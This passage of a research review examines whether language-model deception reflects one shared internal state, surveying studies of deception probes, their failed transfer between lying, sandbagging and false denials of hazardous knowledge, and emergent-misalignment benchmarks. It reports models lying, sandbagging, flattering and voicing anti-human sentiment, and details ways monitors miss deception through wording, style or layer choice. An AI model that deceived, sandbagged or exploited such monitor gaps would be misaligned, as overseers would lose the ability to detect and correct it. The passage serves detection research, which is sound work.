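Questionnaires written for people may not suit language models. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors that were highly consistent on every usual measure of reliability.

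Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests from the same models. AI judges rated all of them and 151 people rated a sample. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could recognise. But the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

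A model that describes itself as honest, fair and trustworthy may therefore behave no better than one that doesn't. Correlations among these self-descriptions show how models present themselves, and a model can describe itself consistently even when its behaviour is very inconsistent.

### Patterns learned from people

Language models might also have learned from human writing which traits go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tested models on data from 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, loneliness and similar subjects. The models saw a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the other six. The paper then compared the correlations between traits in the models' predictions with those in the students' actual answers.

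The larger models reproduced the human pattern and exaggerated it. For Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, the slope relating its correlations to the students' was 1.53. If, among the students, one pair of traits correlated 0.20 more strongly than another, the difference in the model's answers would be about 0.31. Measurement error weakens correlations between real questionnaire scores, which could explain some of the exaggeration. But after the researchers corrected for this, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39.

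If the same happens with dishonesty, a model playing a liar might also cheat and steal more reliably than a real liar would. Hartshorne and May found that such behaviours are only loosely connected in children, but stories often contain characters who are dishonest in everything they do. A model could learn this stereotype and act it out, in which case its dishonest behaviours would correlate because of the persona, even if the people in its training data were much less consistent. This is speculation, since Hsu and colleagues did not test dishonesty and their models were predicting a particular person's answers.

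Hsu and colleagues also looked for the pattern inside the models. For each trait, they found a direction in the activations by comparing prompts that described people with high and low levels of it, then checked whether traits that correlated in the students had similar directions. The match between the two sets of relationships was 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct, but only 0.13 in the base version, before instruction training. Yet the base version also exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. A model can evidently produce strongly correlated answers without a corresponding arrangement of directions, or at least without one that this method detects. Hsu and colleagues say they have not shown that the arrangement produces the answers, even where it exists.

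### From differences between models to a state within one

Even a perfect general factor across models would not show that any of them has a deception state. Suppose that three models each attempt 100 tasks on which they could lie, sandbag, do both or do neither:

| Model | Both | Only lies | Only sandbags | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Q | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| R | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

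Model P lies on 20 tasks and sandbags on 20, model Q does each on 40, and model R does each on 60. Lying and sandbagging therefore correlate perfectly across the three models, and a factor analysis would find a single dishonesty factor.

Within each model, however, the two behaviours are unrelated. Model R sandbags on 36 of the 60 tasks where it lies and 24 of the 40 where it doesn't, which is 60% in both cases. A perfect lie detector would therefore not help predict whether R was sandbagging on a given task.

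Pooling the transcripts could hide this. Across all 300 tasks, the models sandbag on 47% of the tasks where they lie and 36% of the tasks where they don't, a correlation of 0.11. A detector trained on the pooled transcripts might learn only to recognise model R, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence that lying and sandbagging share an internal state.

Conversely, a weak factor across models would be poor evidence against a deception state. Suppose three other models each lie on 40 tasks and sandbag on the same 40. Their totals are identical, so a factor analysis has no differences between models to explain. Yet each model switches between honesty and dishonesty in the way a monitor would need to detect.

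Petrova and Burden's analysis cannot separate these cases because it uses one average score for each model on each behaviour. Researchers would need to observe several behaviours in the same response. They could run one model many times on a single prompt that gives it the chance both to lie and to sandbag, so that only the random choice of words varies. If lying and sandbagging occurred in the same runs, neither the choice of model nor task difficulty could explain the connection. The lie might still have led to the sandbagging, so researchers would also have to compare the model's activations before either occurred.

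## Whether a detector for one kind of deception finds the others

A probe that reads a deception variable should also detect kinds of deception that were missing from its training data. Researchers test this with *transfer* experiments, in which they train a probe on one kind of deception and try it on another. These experiments use individual responses from one model, so differences between models can't produce the result.

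### How a transfer experiment works

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes in simple situations and tested them in more realistic ones. One training set consisted of *instruction pairs*, in which one prompt tells the model to be honest, the other tells it to be deceptive, and both continue with the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the". Because the statement is identical, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probes scored above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading.

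A probe trained on one kind of deception may fail on another because the activations contain no signal of the second kind that a probe can detect. Training a probe directly on the second kind helps check this. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on roleplayed deception in Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored only 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869, so the activations did contain a detectable signal, and the roleplay probe mostly missed it. Either the two behaviours have different internal causes, or they share one and the roleplay data led the probe to learn the wrong direction.

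### Where transfer succeeds

In Nyoma's experiments described earlier, probes transferred perfectly between topics and languages, but every lie came from the same fiction game. Nyoma also tried a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false, and tested probes on different model families. Activations from different families can't be compared directly, so Nyoma represented each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one family scored 0.933 on average on the others, and 0.821 when the game also changed.

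We would expect this result if the model had a general deception state. But both games order the model to say something false, so the probe may have detected the order rather than the deception. The three models were also small (at most 3.8 billion parameters). In addition, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the model families was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from one of them to the third, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so it is unclear whether the original transfer depended on prompt length.

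In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B some prompts with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and others that told it directly to be honest or deceptive. A probe trained on the spontaneous cases scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, almost matching the 1.000 of a probe trained on instructed cases. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous cases was weaker, with a best score of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases.

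These results are the strongest evidence for a shared state, because an order to lie cannot explain them. Other similarities between the two sets could still explain them, since the same AI model wrote all the scenarios and every prompt contained a situation, a true fact and a question about that fact.

Transfer was much more lopsided when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. After training on spontaneous cases, it identified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. After training on instructed cases, it identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on instructed lies, which are the easiest to collect, might therefore detect spontaneous deception but often fail to identify its type.

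### Where transfer fails

The widest tests use Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote themselves, divided into seven sets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five of these sets and on a set of instruction pairs. The probes averaged 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.732 on the other sets. In six of the 30 tests on other sets, the probe scored below 0.5, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

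Detectors fail most severely on a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has already shown that it knows. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on direct fabrications and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their standard linear probe scored 0.14 on these denials, far below chance. A probe trained on the denials scored 0.94, though it had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

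Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instruction pairs could produce one probe that detects every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the statements, the layer and the part of the response. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. On Gemma, the other three choices together explained about 6%.

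That figure doesn't by itself count against a single deception variable, because some pairs might be better than others at detecting all kinds of deception. It matters more whether different kinds need different pairs. Across ten test sets, the usual pair averaged 0.689 and the best all-round pair 0.721, but choosing the best pair for each set raised the average to 0.797. For example, a pair about lying under pressure raised the score on one set of factual lies from 0.374 to 0.697, while a pair about concealment worked well for sandbagging.

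A winner chosen for each set after seeing the results may have won partly by luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the winner on half of each set and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The specialisation is therefore real, although the winner often changed.

However, the specialised probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated with one another at about 0.85. This pattern fits a few shared directions better than one direction or sixteen.

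Hopkins and colleagues built detectors by fine-tuning models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. The detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lie in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than the same models without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging. But training on false denials of ability in one task did help detectors recognise deliberately bad chess. Surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did.

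Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to identify why it gave an answer. If so, training could not teach it to report the cause. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about internal states than a failed probe would be. Their labels may also be wrong when a model is playing a role, as in the painkiller case.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that format similarly affected activation probes. They trained five probes on instruction pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Four scored above 0.95 on new scenarios where the honest and deceptive cases had the same answer, as in training, but none of the five scored above 0.706 when the answers differed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on a test where the answers differed, using a 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may represent deception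 in a way that transfers better.

### Could the probe be at fault?

Even if a model had a perfect deception variable, a probe trained on one kind of deception might miss others, because it may not learn to measure that variable. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one for deception and one for how confident the wording is. In the training data, lies raise the first by 1 and the second by 3. A probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations for lies and for honest answers will give deception a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 3.

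Suppose that a new kind of lie also raises the deception state by 1, but lowers confidence by 1. The probe's score changes by 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, so the probe ranks these lies below honest answers, even though both kinds of lie raise the deception state by the same amount.

Something similar may explain the reversed scores for denials of hazardous knowledge. In the Llama data that Al Zami and colleagues analysed, 125 of the 139 lies were statements of ignorance, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were. A detector that flagged every statement of ignorance would score 0.916 without reading any activations. One that treated such statements as a sign of honesty would score 0.084, close to the original Liars' Bench probe's 0.12. The reversal could therefore come from the wording rather than from the model representing these lies backwards.

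Results also depend on the layer. With the same training method, Al Zami and colleagues' probe scored 0.109 on these denials at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. But the higher score is not good evidence that the probe detects deception, because the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions they tried at layer 40 scored at least 0.926. Honest and dishonest answers in this set differ so much in wording that even a random direction can separate them.

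*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a probe trained on narrow data can miss a signal that is present. Probes for the Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on ordinary text but failed when the model wrote in an unusual style. For the largest model, the average score across eight styles, such as pirate talk and Shakespearean English, was 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.983. This shows that a probe can learn to ignore style, but the kind of deception stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is not evidence that lying and sandbagging share an internal state.

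Yoo and Skapars come closer to testing that. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, then searched for a small set on which the roleplay probe would transfer well. With 14 components on average, the probe's score on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. With 15, its score on reports that conceal insider trading rose from 0.706 to 0.929. The roleplay data always determined how the probe weighted the components, so roleplayed deception evidently has something in common with both behaviours.

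The search used labelled examples of the new behaviour to decide which components to keep, and a developer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have those examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore also had a language model choose components by reading descriptions of what each seemed to represent. This raised the insider-trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score to only 0.662. The evidence that developers could find a shared signal in advance is good for insider trading but weak for sandbagging.

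### One direction, a subspace or a cone

Researchers can also compare deception directions without testing any detector. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite ways. For arrows of length 1, it is calculated the same way as a probe's score, so (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6.

Luikham found a cosine of 0.519 between the directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication, and 0.435 between the corresponding directions for omission. Two random directions in that model would typically have a cosine of about 0.011, so the overlap is large. If both fabrication directions contain the same amount of a shared part, that part is √0.519, or about 0.72, of each direction's length. The same calculation gives the loadings of two indicators that load equally on one factor.

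There was almost no overlap just before the model began to respond, when the cosines were 0.052 and 0.008. A probe trained at that point on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604 on other spontaneous cases. The shared part therefore seems to develop as the model writes. It could be a deception state that forms during the answer, or it could reflect features of the deceptive text.

Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A difference in signal strength could explain this, but the cosine between the probes can't, because it is the same both ways. Suppose instructed deception shifts the activations by 6 units along one direction and spontaneous deception shifts them by 2 along another, with a cosine of 0.5 between the two and random variation of 1 unit in every direction. The spontaneous probe then picks up 3 of the 6 units and scores 0.98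 on instructed cases, while the instructed probe picks up 1 of the 2 units and scores 0.76 on spontaneous cases. Better transfer in one direction therefore doesn't show that one kind of deception is more basic than the other.

Kumar compared several ideas about how a model might represent deception. The simplest is that every kind of deception shifts the model's activations along the same direction. A second is that the kinds have different directions, but these all lie in a *subspace* with few dimensions, such as a plane. A third is that the directions lie in a *cone*, where each is a mix of a few basic directions in positive amounts. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), although both lie in the same plane.

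Kumar rejects the idea of a single deception direction partly because a probe limited to one principal component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes with five or more recovered the signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, which need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. A linear probe with five components also combines them into a single direction. The better evidence is that probes trained on one kind of deception failed to transfer to other kinds, even when Kumar chose a more suitable layer for each kind.

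Kumar also found no statistically significant subspace for any kind of deception, and concludes that the signal is spread across many features that are each too weak to detect alone. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had reported a compact "honesty subspace" in two models, made up of the features whose activity changed most when a prompt told the model to answer deceptively. Those features might respond to the instruction itself, so they may not be active when a model deceives without one.

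A probe trained on one kind of deception sometimes ranks lies of another kind below honest answers. These reversed scores are evidence against a narrow cone. If the cone's basic directions are all within 90 degrees of each other, no two kinds of deception can have directions with a negative cosine. A probe built from the difference between averages should then rarely give reversed scores, but the one that Moustafa and colleagues trained also gave a reversed score, 0.14, on denials of hazardous knowledge. Even this result is uncertain because of how those denials were worded.

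*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised directions both exist. It tested probes on five types of truth, including definitions and ethical claims, and on several kinds of lying. Some probes trained on one type performed poorly on another, while a probe trained on all the types together performed well. The paper takes this as proof that general directions exist, but a probe trained this way might have combined several specialised directions into one.

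Testing a probe on a type of deception left out of its training data gives stronger evidence. Probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on five sets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one set. Without the denials of hazardous knowledge, the average was 0.915. More varied training data doesn't always help, though. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their tests.

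Even if every pair of directions overlaps, there may be no part that all of them share. Suppose lying involves inventing details and avoiding suspicion, omission involves avoiding suspicion and withholding facts, and sandbagging involves withholding effort or facts and inventing an excuse. With one entry each for inventing, avoiding suspicion and withholding, the three directions are:

| Behaviour | Inventing | Avoiding suspicion | Withholding |
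|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sandbagging | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair has a cosine of 0.5, about the same as Luikham found, but no feature is active in all three behaviours. A probe trained on an equal mixture of the three would have the direction (1, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.82 with each of them. It would detect all three behaviours well without measuring any state common to all three.

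### When a successful probe reads something else

To find out how much their probes depended on wording, Al Zami and colleagues collected 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested directions made by comparing the model's activations when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones. The best of these directions had averaged 0.916 across the different sets, well above the ordinary probes, but it scored 0.721 on the identical answers, which was within the range of random directions.

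A direction built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer did better, at 0.793. It also beat random directions on identical answers from Mistral, but not on a small set from Gemma. This direction seems to detect whether the model can answer the question. That helps expose a false denial, but the direction would also be active when the model answered truthfully.

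Outside the hazardous-knowledge set, the direction that transferred best came from comparing sycophantic characters with ones who resist flattery. It averaged 0.936 even though none of these characters had instructions to deceive. We can't tell from this score whether sycophancy and lying share an internal state or involve a similar manner of speaking.

Wording is not the only alternative to a common cause. Take the earlier network in which lying, omission and sandbagging influence one another through links of strength 0.5. Suppose that each behaviour has its own internal direction, with a reading of +1 when the behaviour occurs and −1 when it doesn't. A probe could add up some or all of these readings:

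| Readings that the probe adds | AUROC for lying |
|---|---|
| Omission | 0.81 |
| Omission and sandbagging | 0.87 |
| Lying, omission and sandbagging | 0.97 |

The second row is a transfer result because the probe has never used a lie. When lying occurs, both of the other behaviours occur 71% of the time, exactly one occurs 19% of the time and neither occurs 10% of the time. When lying doesn't occur, both occur 10% of the time, exactly one occurs 19% of the time and neither occurs 71% of the time. If we pick one case with lying and one without, the case with lying has the higher total 78% of the time and the two are equal 17% of the time. Counting ties as half gives 0.87.

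The links are equally strong, so the same scores apply for detecting omission or sandbagging. The total therefore predicts every member of the network but, like the total of the limits in the mutualism example, causes none of them. Training on two behaviours also gives better transfer than training on one, so we would expect the improvement that Al Zami and colleagues found with more varied training data under either a network or a common cause.

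A developer could use a probe that adds together signals of omission and sandbagging as a monitor, but it would be less dependable than one that detected a common cause of lying, omission and sandbagging. If further training broke the links between lying and the other two behaviours, the probe would no longer detect lies at all.

One way to distinguish the network from the equivalent common-cause model is to test such a probe on responses that contain a lie but no omission or sandbagging. In the network, the total for omission and sandbagging is −2 both for these responses and for fully honest ones, so the probe would score 0.5. In the common-cause model, the hidden variable θ averages −0.5 when only lying occurs and −1.5 when none of the behaviours does. A probe that read θ would still score 0.84.

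This test requires accurate labels for every kind of deception in each response, and these are hard to get. Luikham noticed that the AI judge sometimes recorded only a fabrication when the response also left something out. With labels like these, a probe might seem to transfer from fabrication to omission because some of the training examples labeled as fabrication also contained omissions.

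## Comparing the effects of one change on many behaviours

Transfer experiments show which kinds of deception a detector recognises, but they don't change the model. Researchers can also change a model, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its instructions, and measure how much each dishonest behaviour changes. If the intervention acts only through one hidden variable, the behaviours must change in fixed proportions.

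### The proportionality test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derive these proportions from the equation for the common-cause model, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ. Suppose a developer picks half of a large set of language models at random and gives them extra honesty training. T is 1 for the models that receive it and 0 for the rest. If the training affects the indicators only through η, the ε terms still average zero in both groups. The average score on indicator i is then:

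E(Xᵢ | T) = λᵢ E(η | T)

E stands for an average, and the bar means "among models with this value of T". Subtracting the untrained group's average from the trained group's gives the shift:

E(Xᵢ | T = 1) − E(Xᵢ | T = 0) = λᵢ [E(η | T = 1) − E(η | T = 0)]

The part in square brackets is the change in the hidden variable, which is the same for every indicator. Dividing each indicator's shift by its loading must therefore give the same number each time. The *proportionality test* checks whether it does.

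In the earlier example, lying, omission, sandbagging and sycophancy had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If training lowers η by 0.5, their scores should fall by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If every score dropped by 0.40 instead, the result would fail the test, because the drop in lying would imply that η fell by 0.44 (0.40 ÷ 0.9), while the drop in sycophancy would imply that it fell by 0.67 (0.40 ÷ 0.6).

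T can be a treatment or any other variable, including a later event, as long as it gives no further information about the indicators once η is fixed. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used this to test a life-satisfaction questionnaire against records of who later died.

The questionnaire has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7, and a single factor explains much of the variation in their answers. In a study of about 13,000 people, the most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die within four years than the least satisfied third. When the researchers analysed the statements separately, the reduction was between 15% and 28% for four of them. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was only 2%, which could easily be chance.

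To test the proportions formally, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt compared the average answers of people who died with those of people who survived. If the proportions held, their test statistic would average 4, and chance would produce a value as high as the 57.25 they found in about one in 90 billion studies. So no single life-satisfaction variable accounts for the whole relationship between answers to this questionnaire and mortality.

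That version of the test depends on estimates of the loadings, which can be wrong if, for example, two statements have similar wording. A second version doesn't need these estimates but requires at least three groups. For language models, the groups could be copies without honesty training and copies with two different kinds of it. If a single variable underlies both lying and sandbagging, a kind of training that reduces lying twice as much as the other must also reduce sandbagging twice as much. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided people into four groups by survival and exercise, and the questionnaire failed this version too. The second version may suit language models better than the first, because there are too few distinct models to estimate loadings well, but researchers can train many copies of one model.

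### The same test in genetics

Geneticists use a similar test to check whether a gene variant acts through a common factor. *Genetic structure of major depression symptoms across clinical and community cohorts* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers fit one model in which the variant affects every symptom through the factor, and another in which it affects each symptom separately. If the second model fits much better, the variant's effects are out of proportion to the loadings.

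Many genetic variants do seem to have specific effects. Nagel, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Item-level analyses reveal genetic heterogeneity in neuroticism*, analysed answers to 12 questions about worry, mood and similar subjects. They found 255 regions of the genome associated with the answers, 138 of them specific to a single question. That count may exaggerate how specific the effects are, since a region can reach the strict significance threshold on one question and narrowly miss it on another.

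The test also works for whole traits. In *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025), de la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob examined a genetic version of g, based on the variants that influence seven cognitive tests. Its genetic correlation with educational attainment, which measures how far the same variants influence both, was 0.44. But two of the tests, verbal-numerical reasoning and matrix puzzles, had much stronger links with education than their loadings implied. When the researchers added direct links between education and these two tests to the model, the correlation with g fell to 0.29.

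Schizophrenia had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with the same factor and passed the test. A factor can therefore be an adequate summary for one purpose and misleading for another. Even if a dishonesty factor passed the test for one kind of safety training, a developer would still have to test it for other kinds.

Large samples make even trivial departures from proportionality statistically significant. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore also measure the typical gap between the observed correlations and those that the loadings imply. For total brain volume and g, the departure was statistically significant, but the typical gap was 0.07, below their default threshold of 0.10. Studies of language models can easily collect thousands of responses, so they should also report the size of a departure.

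Researchers can also read too much into a variant passing the test. *Genomic dimensions deconstruct the clinical heterogeneity of bipolar disorder* (2026) interprets variants that pass as acting through the common factor. But a variant fails only if the probability is below 5 in 100 million, so it could depart noticeably from the expected proportions and still pass. The result can also depend on the version of the test. According to *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (2025), one version supported genetic effects on a general factor of mental illness, while a later version did not.

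### Why failure is more informative than success

Even a perfect pass does not establish a common cause. In the mutualism example, lying, omission and sandbagging strengthened one another with interaction weights of 0.2, and all three had equal loadings. The proportionality test therefore requires any change to shift all three by the same amount. Starting from limits of 3 and final levels of 5, three different changes have these effects:

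| Change | Lying | Omission | Sandbagging | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit for lying by 1 | +1.111 | +0.278 | +0.278 | Fails |
| Raise all three limits by 1 | +1.667 | +1.667 | +1.667 | Passes |
| Raise every interaction weight to 0.25 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes |

The first two rows follow from the earlier solution, x₁ = (5/18)(4K₁ + K₂ + K₃). Adding 1 to K₁ adds 20/18 to lying and 5/18 to each of the other two tendencies. Adding 1 to all three limits adds 30/18 to each tendency. In the third row, each tendency settles at 3 ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 6. Two of the three changes pass, even though the system has no common cause.

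Broad safety training could easily resemble the second row. If its examples discourage lying, omission and sandbagging about equally, all three will fall together whether or not they share a cause. Links between the indicators don't necessarily cause a failure either, since VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that their theorem can hold even when indicators affect one another.

A failure is more informative than a pass because the structural claim covers every possible change, so one clear failure refutes it. A pass shows only that one change affected the behaviours in the right proportions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would count passes across many different treatments and outcomes as evidence for a common cause, though not as proof. Narrow treatments are the most useful for this because a common cause and a network are most likely to predict different shifts under them.

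But the test can fail even when there is a deception variable. Suppose fine-tuning a model on false product claims raises η by 0.5 and also directly teaches the model to make such claims, which adds 0.3 to its lying score. Lying rises by 0.75 in total, while omission, sandbagging and sycophancy rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Dividing each rise by its loading gives 0.83 for lying and 0.5 for the rest. These values differ, so the test fails, even though the deception variable caused most of the change.

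A researcher could try to avoid this problem by leaving out the behaviour that the training targeted. In this example, the other three behaviours would pass. But omission and sandbagging would also pass in the first row of the table, since both rise by 0.278. Leaving out the targeted behaviour removes the direct effect of training, but it can also remove the evidence that distinguishes a network from a common cause.

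### Changing one behaviour and watching the others

In a *spread test*, researchers change one behaviour without affecting the supposed common cause, then check whether the other behaviours change with it. The others should change if the behaviours form a network, but stay the same if they only share a common cause. The filter described earlier, which replaced every lie with a true answer, was a spread test.

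In the mutualism example, suppose developers prevent all lying throughout training. Lying then can't strengthen omission and sandbagging, so each settles at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 3.75 instead of 5. A filter on the finished model might not reduce omission or sandbagging, because the tendencies strengthened one another during training and may now be independent. If the filter reduced neither, that would be evidence against links that operate during a conversation, but not against mutualism during training.

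It is hard to change one behaviour without also changing its supposed cause. A filter changes only the model's output, although the edited transcript might still affect the model's persona. Fine-tuning a model not to lie is riskier because it could lower the deception variable, and omission and sandbagging would then decrease whether the behaviours share that cause or influence one another in a network. Researchers could check for this with a probe they believe measures the deception variable. If its readings stayed the same while omission and sandbagging decreased, a network would be the better explanation, provided the probe really measured the variable.

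If training reduced lying but didn't change the other behaviours, that would rule out a strong effect of lying on those behaviours under those conditions. It would also show that the training hadn't worked through a cause that lying shares with all of them, though such a cause could still exist.

### Eight behaviours after narrow fine-tuning

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, carried out a large set of comparisons that resemble the proportionality test. They were studying emergent misalignment and wanted to know which behaviours change when a model learns from narrow bad data. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight:

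- abusive or toxic content
- anti-human sentiment, such as wanting to replace human oversight
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination, or made-up information
- sycophancy

The team fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which produced 104 models. Many of the datasets contained bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, law or finance. Others contained insecure code or sycophantic answers. They then tested each model on up to 3,202 items, about 400 for each behaviour, and left out items on the same subject as its training data. Two AI judges scored the responses.

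For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. This helped separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general.

EMERGE measures each change in a behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, its shift is 0.5, because it rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad data and −0.023 in the comparison models. Shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

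Researchers usually summarise emergent misalignment with one number, the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average size of the shifts. It was much less informative about which behaviours had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. Extending the test to 56 questions reduced this only to 35.8%.

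The rate of bad answers to the eight questions predicted deception worst, explaining 28% of the variation in deception shifts, compared with 43% for sycophancy, 77% for hallucination and 79% for anti-human sentiment. Models trained on incorrect mathematics gave no bad answers to these questions on average, yet their deception shift was 0.31.

Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception differed most in 63% of those cases. A developer who relied on the single rate could therefore treat two models as equally safe when one deceived people much more often.

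Some of these differences may be random. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times what the researchers would expect from the choice of test items alone. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the profile would vary across random seeds.

### Does one dimension explain the shifts?

In an appendix, Domingues and colleagues report how many independent dimensions the shifts contain. They calculated the principal components of the 104 profiles, squared each component's share of the variance, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. The result would be 1 if all eight behaviours always moved together and 8 if they varied independently. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data to break any connection between behaviours.

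The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. The second accounted for 9.8% and consisted mainly of deception. This looks like strong evidence for a shared variable, with deception partly separate from it. If the variable is real, it is more like a general disposition to behave well than a deception variable, because it also covers discrimination and toxic content.

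However, the analysis doesn't test proportionality, because the team subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the models trained on it before calculating the components. The components therefore describe how different models responded to the same data, not how one model responded to different data. Some models changed more than others. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

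If training affects some models more strongly than others, that difference will produce one large component whether the models have one deception variable or several dishonest tendencies. In the mutualism example, raising the limit for lying by 1 shifts the three behaviours by 1.111, 0.278 and 0.278, and raising it by 2 doubles each shift. If one model received the smaller change and another the larger, a single component would explain all the variation between them, even though each model would fail the proportionality test.

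The single misalignment rate is a noisy measure because it is based on eight questions, so it would leave some of the variation unexplained even if one hidden variable drove every behaviour. The unexplained 40.5% is a good reason not to rely on that rate, but it doesn't show that there are several hidden causes.

A closer approximation would be to check, for each model separately, whether different datasets shift its behaviours in the same proportions. This version of the test needs no loadings, and it could be run on the EMERGE results for each model and dataset.

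The averages that Domingues and colleagues report count against the simplest common-cause model. Deception shifted by similar amounts in Gemma-4-31B (0.425) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.446), but hallucination shifted by 0.001 in Gemma and 0.406 in Llama. One variable with the same loadings in both models should have shifted hallucination by similar amounts too. Either more than one variable changed, or the loadings differ between models. If the loadings differ, developers can't assume that a relationship between behaviours in one model will hold in another.

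The comparison models provide another hint that these tendencies are separate. Training on good answers reduced deception, with an average shift of −0.114, but left sycophancy unchanged and slightly increased hallucination. Both behaviours could have fallen, since the original models were sycophantic 23% of the time and hallucinated 29% of the time on average. If a single variable controlled all three behaviours, the training should have reduced them together.

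### How ceilings and scoring rules can mislead

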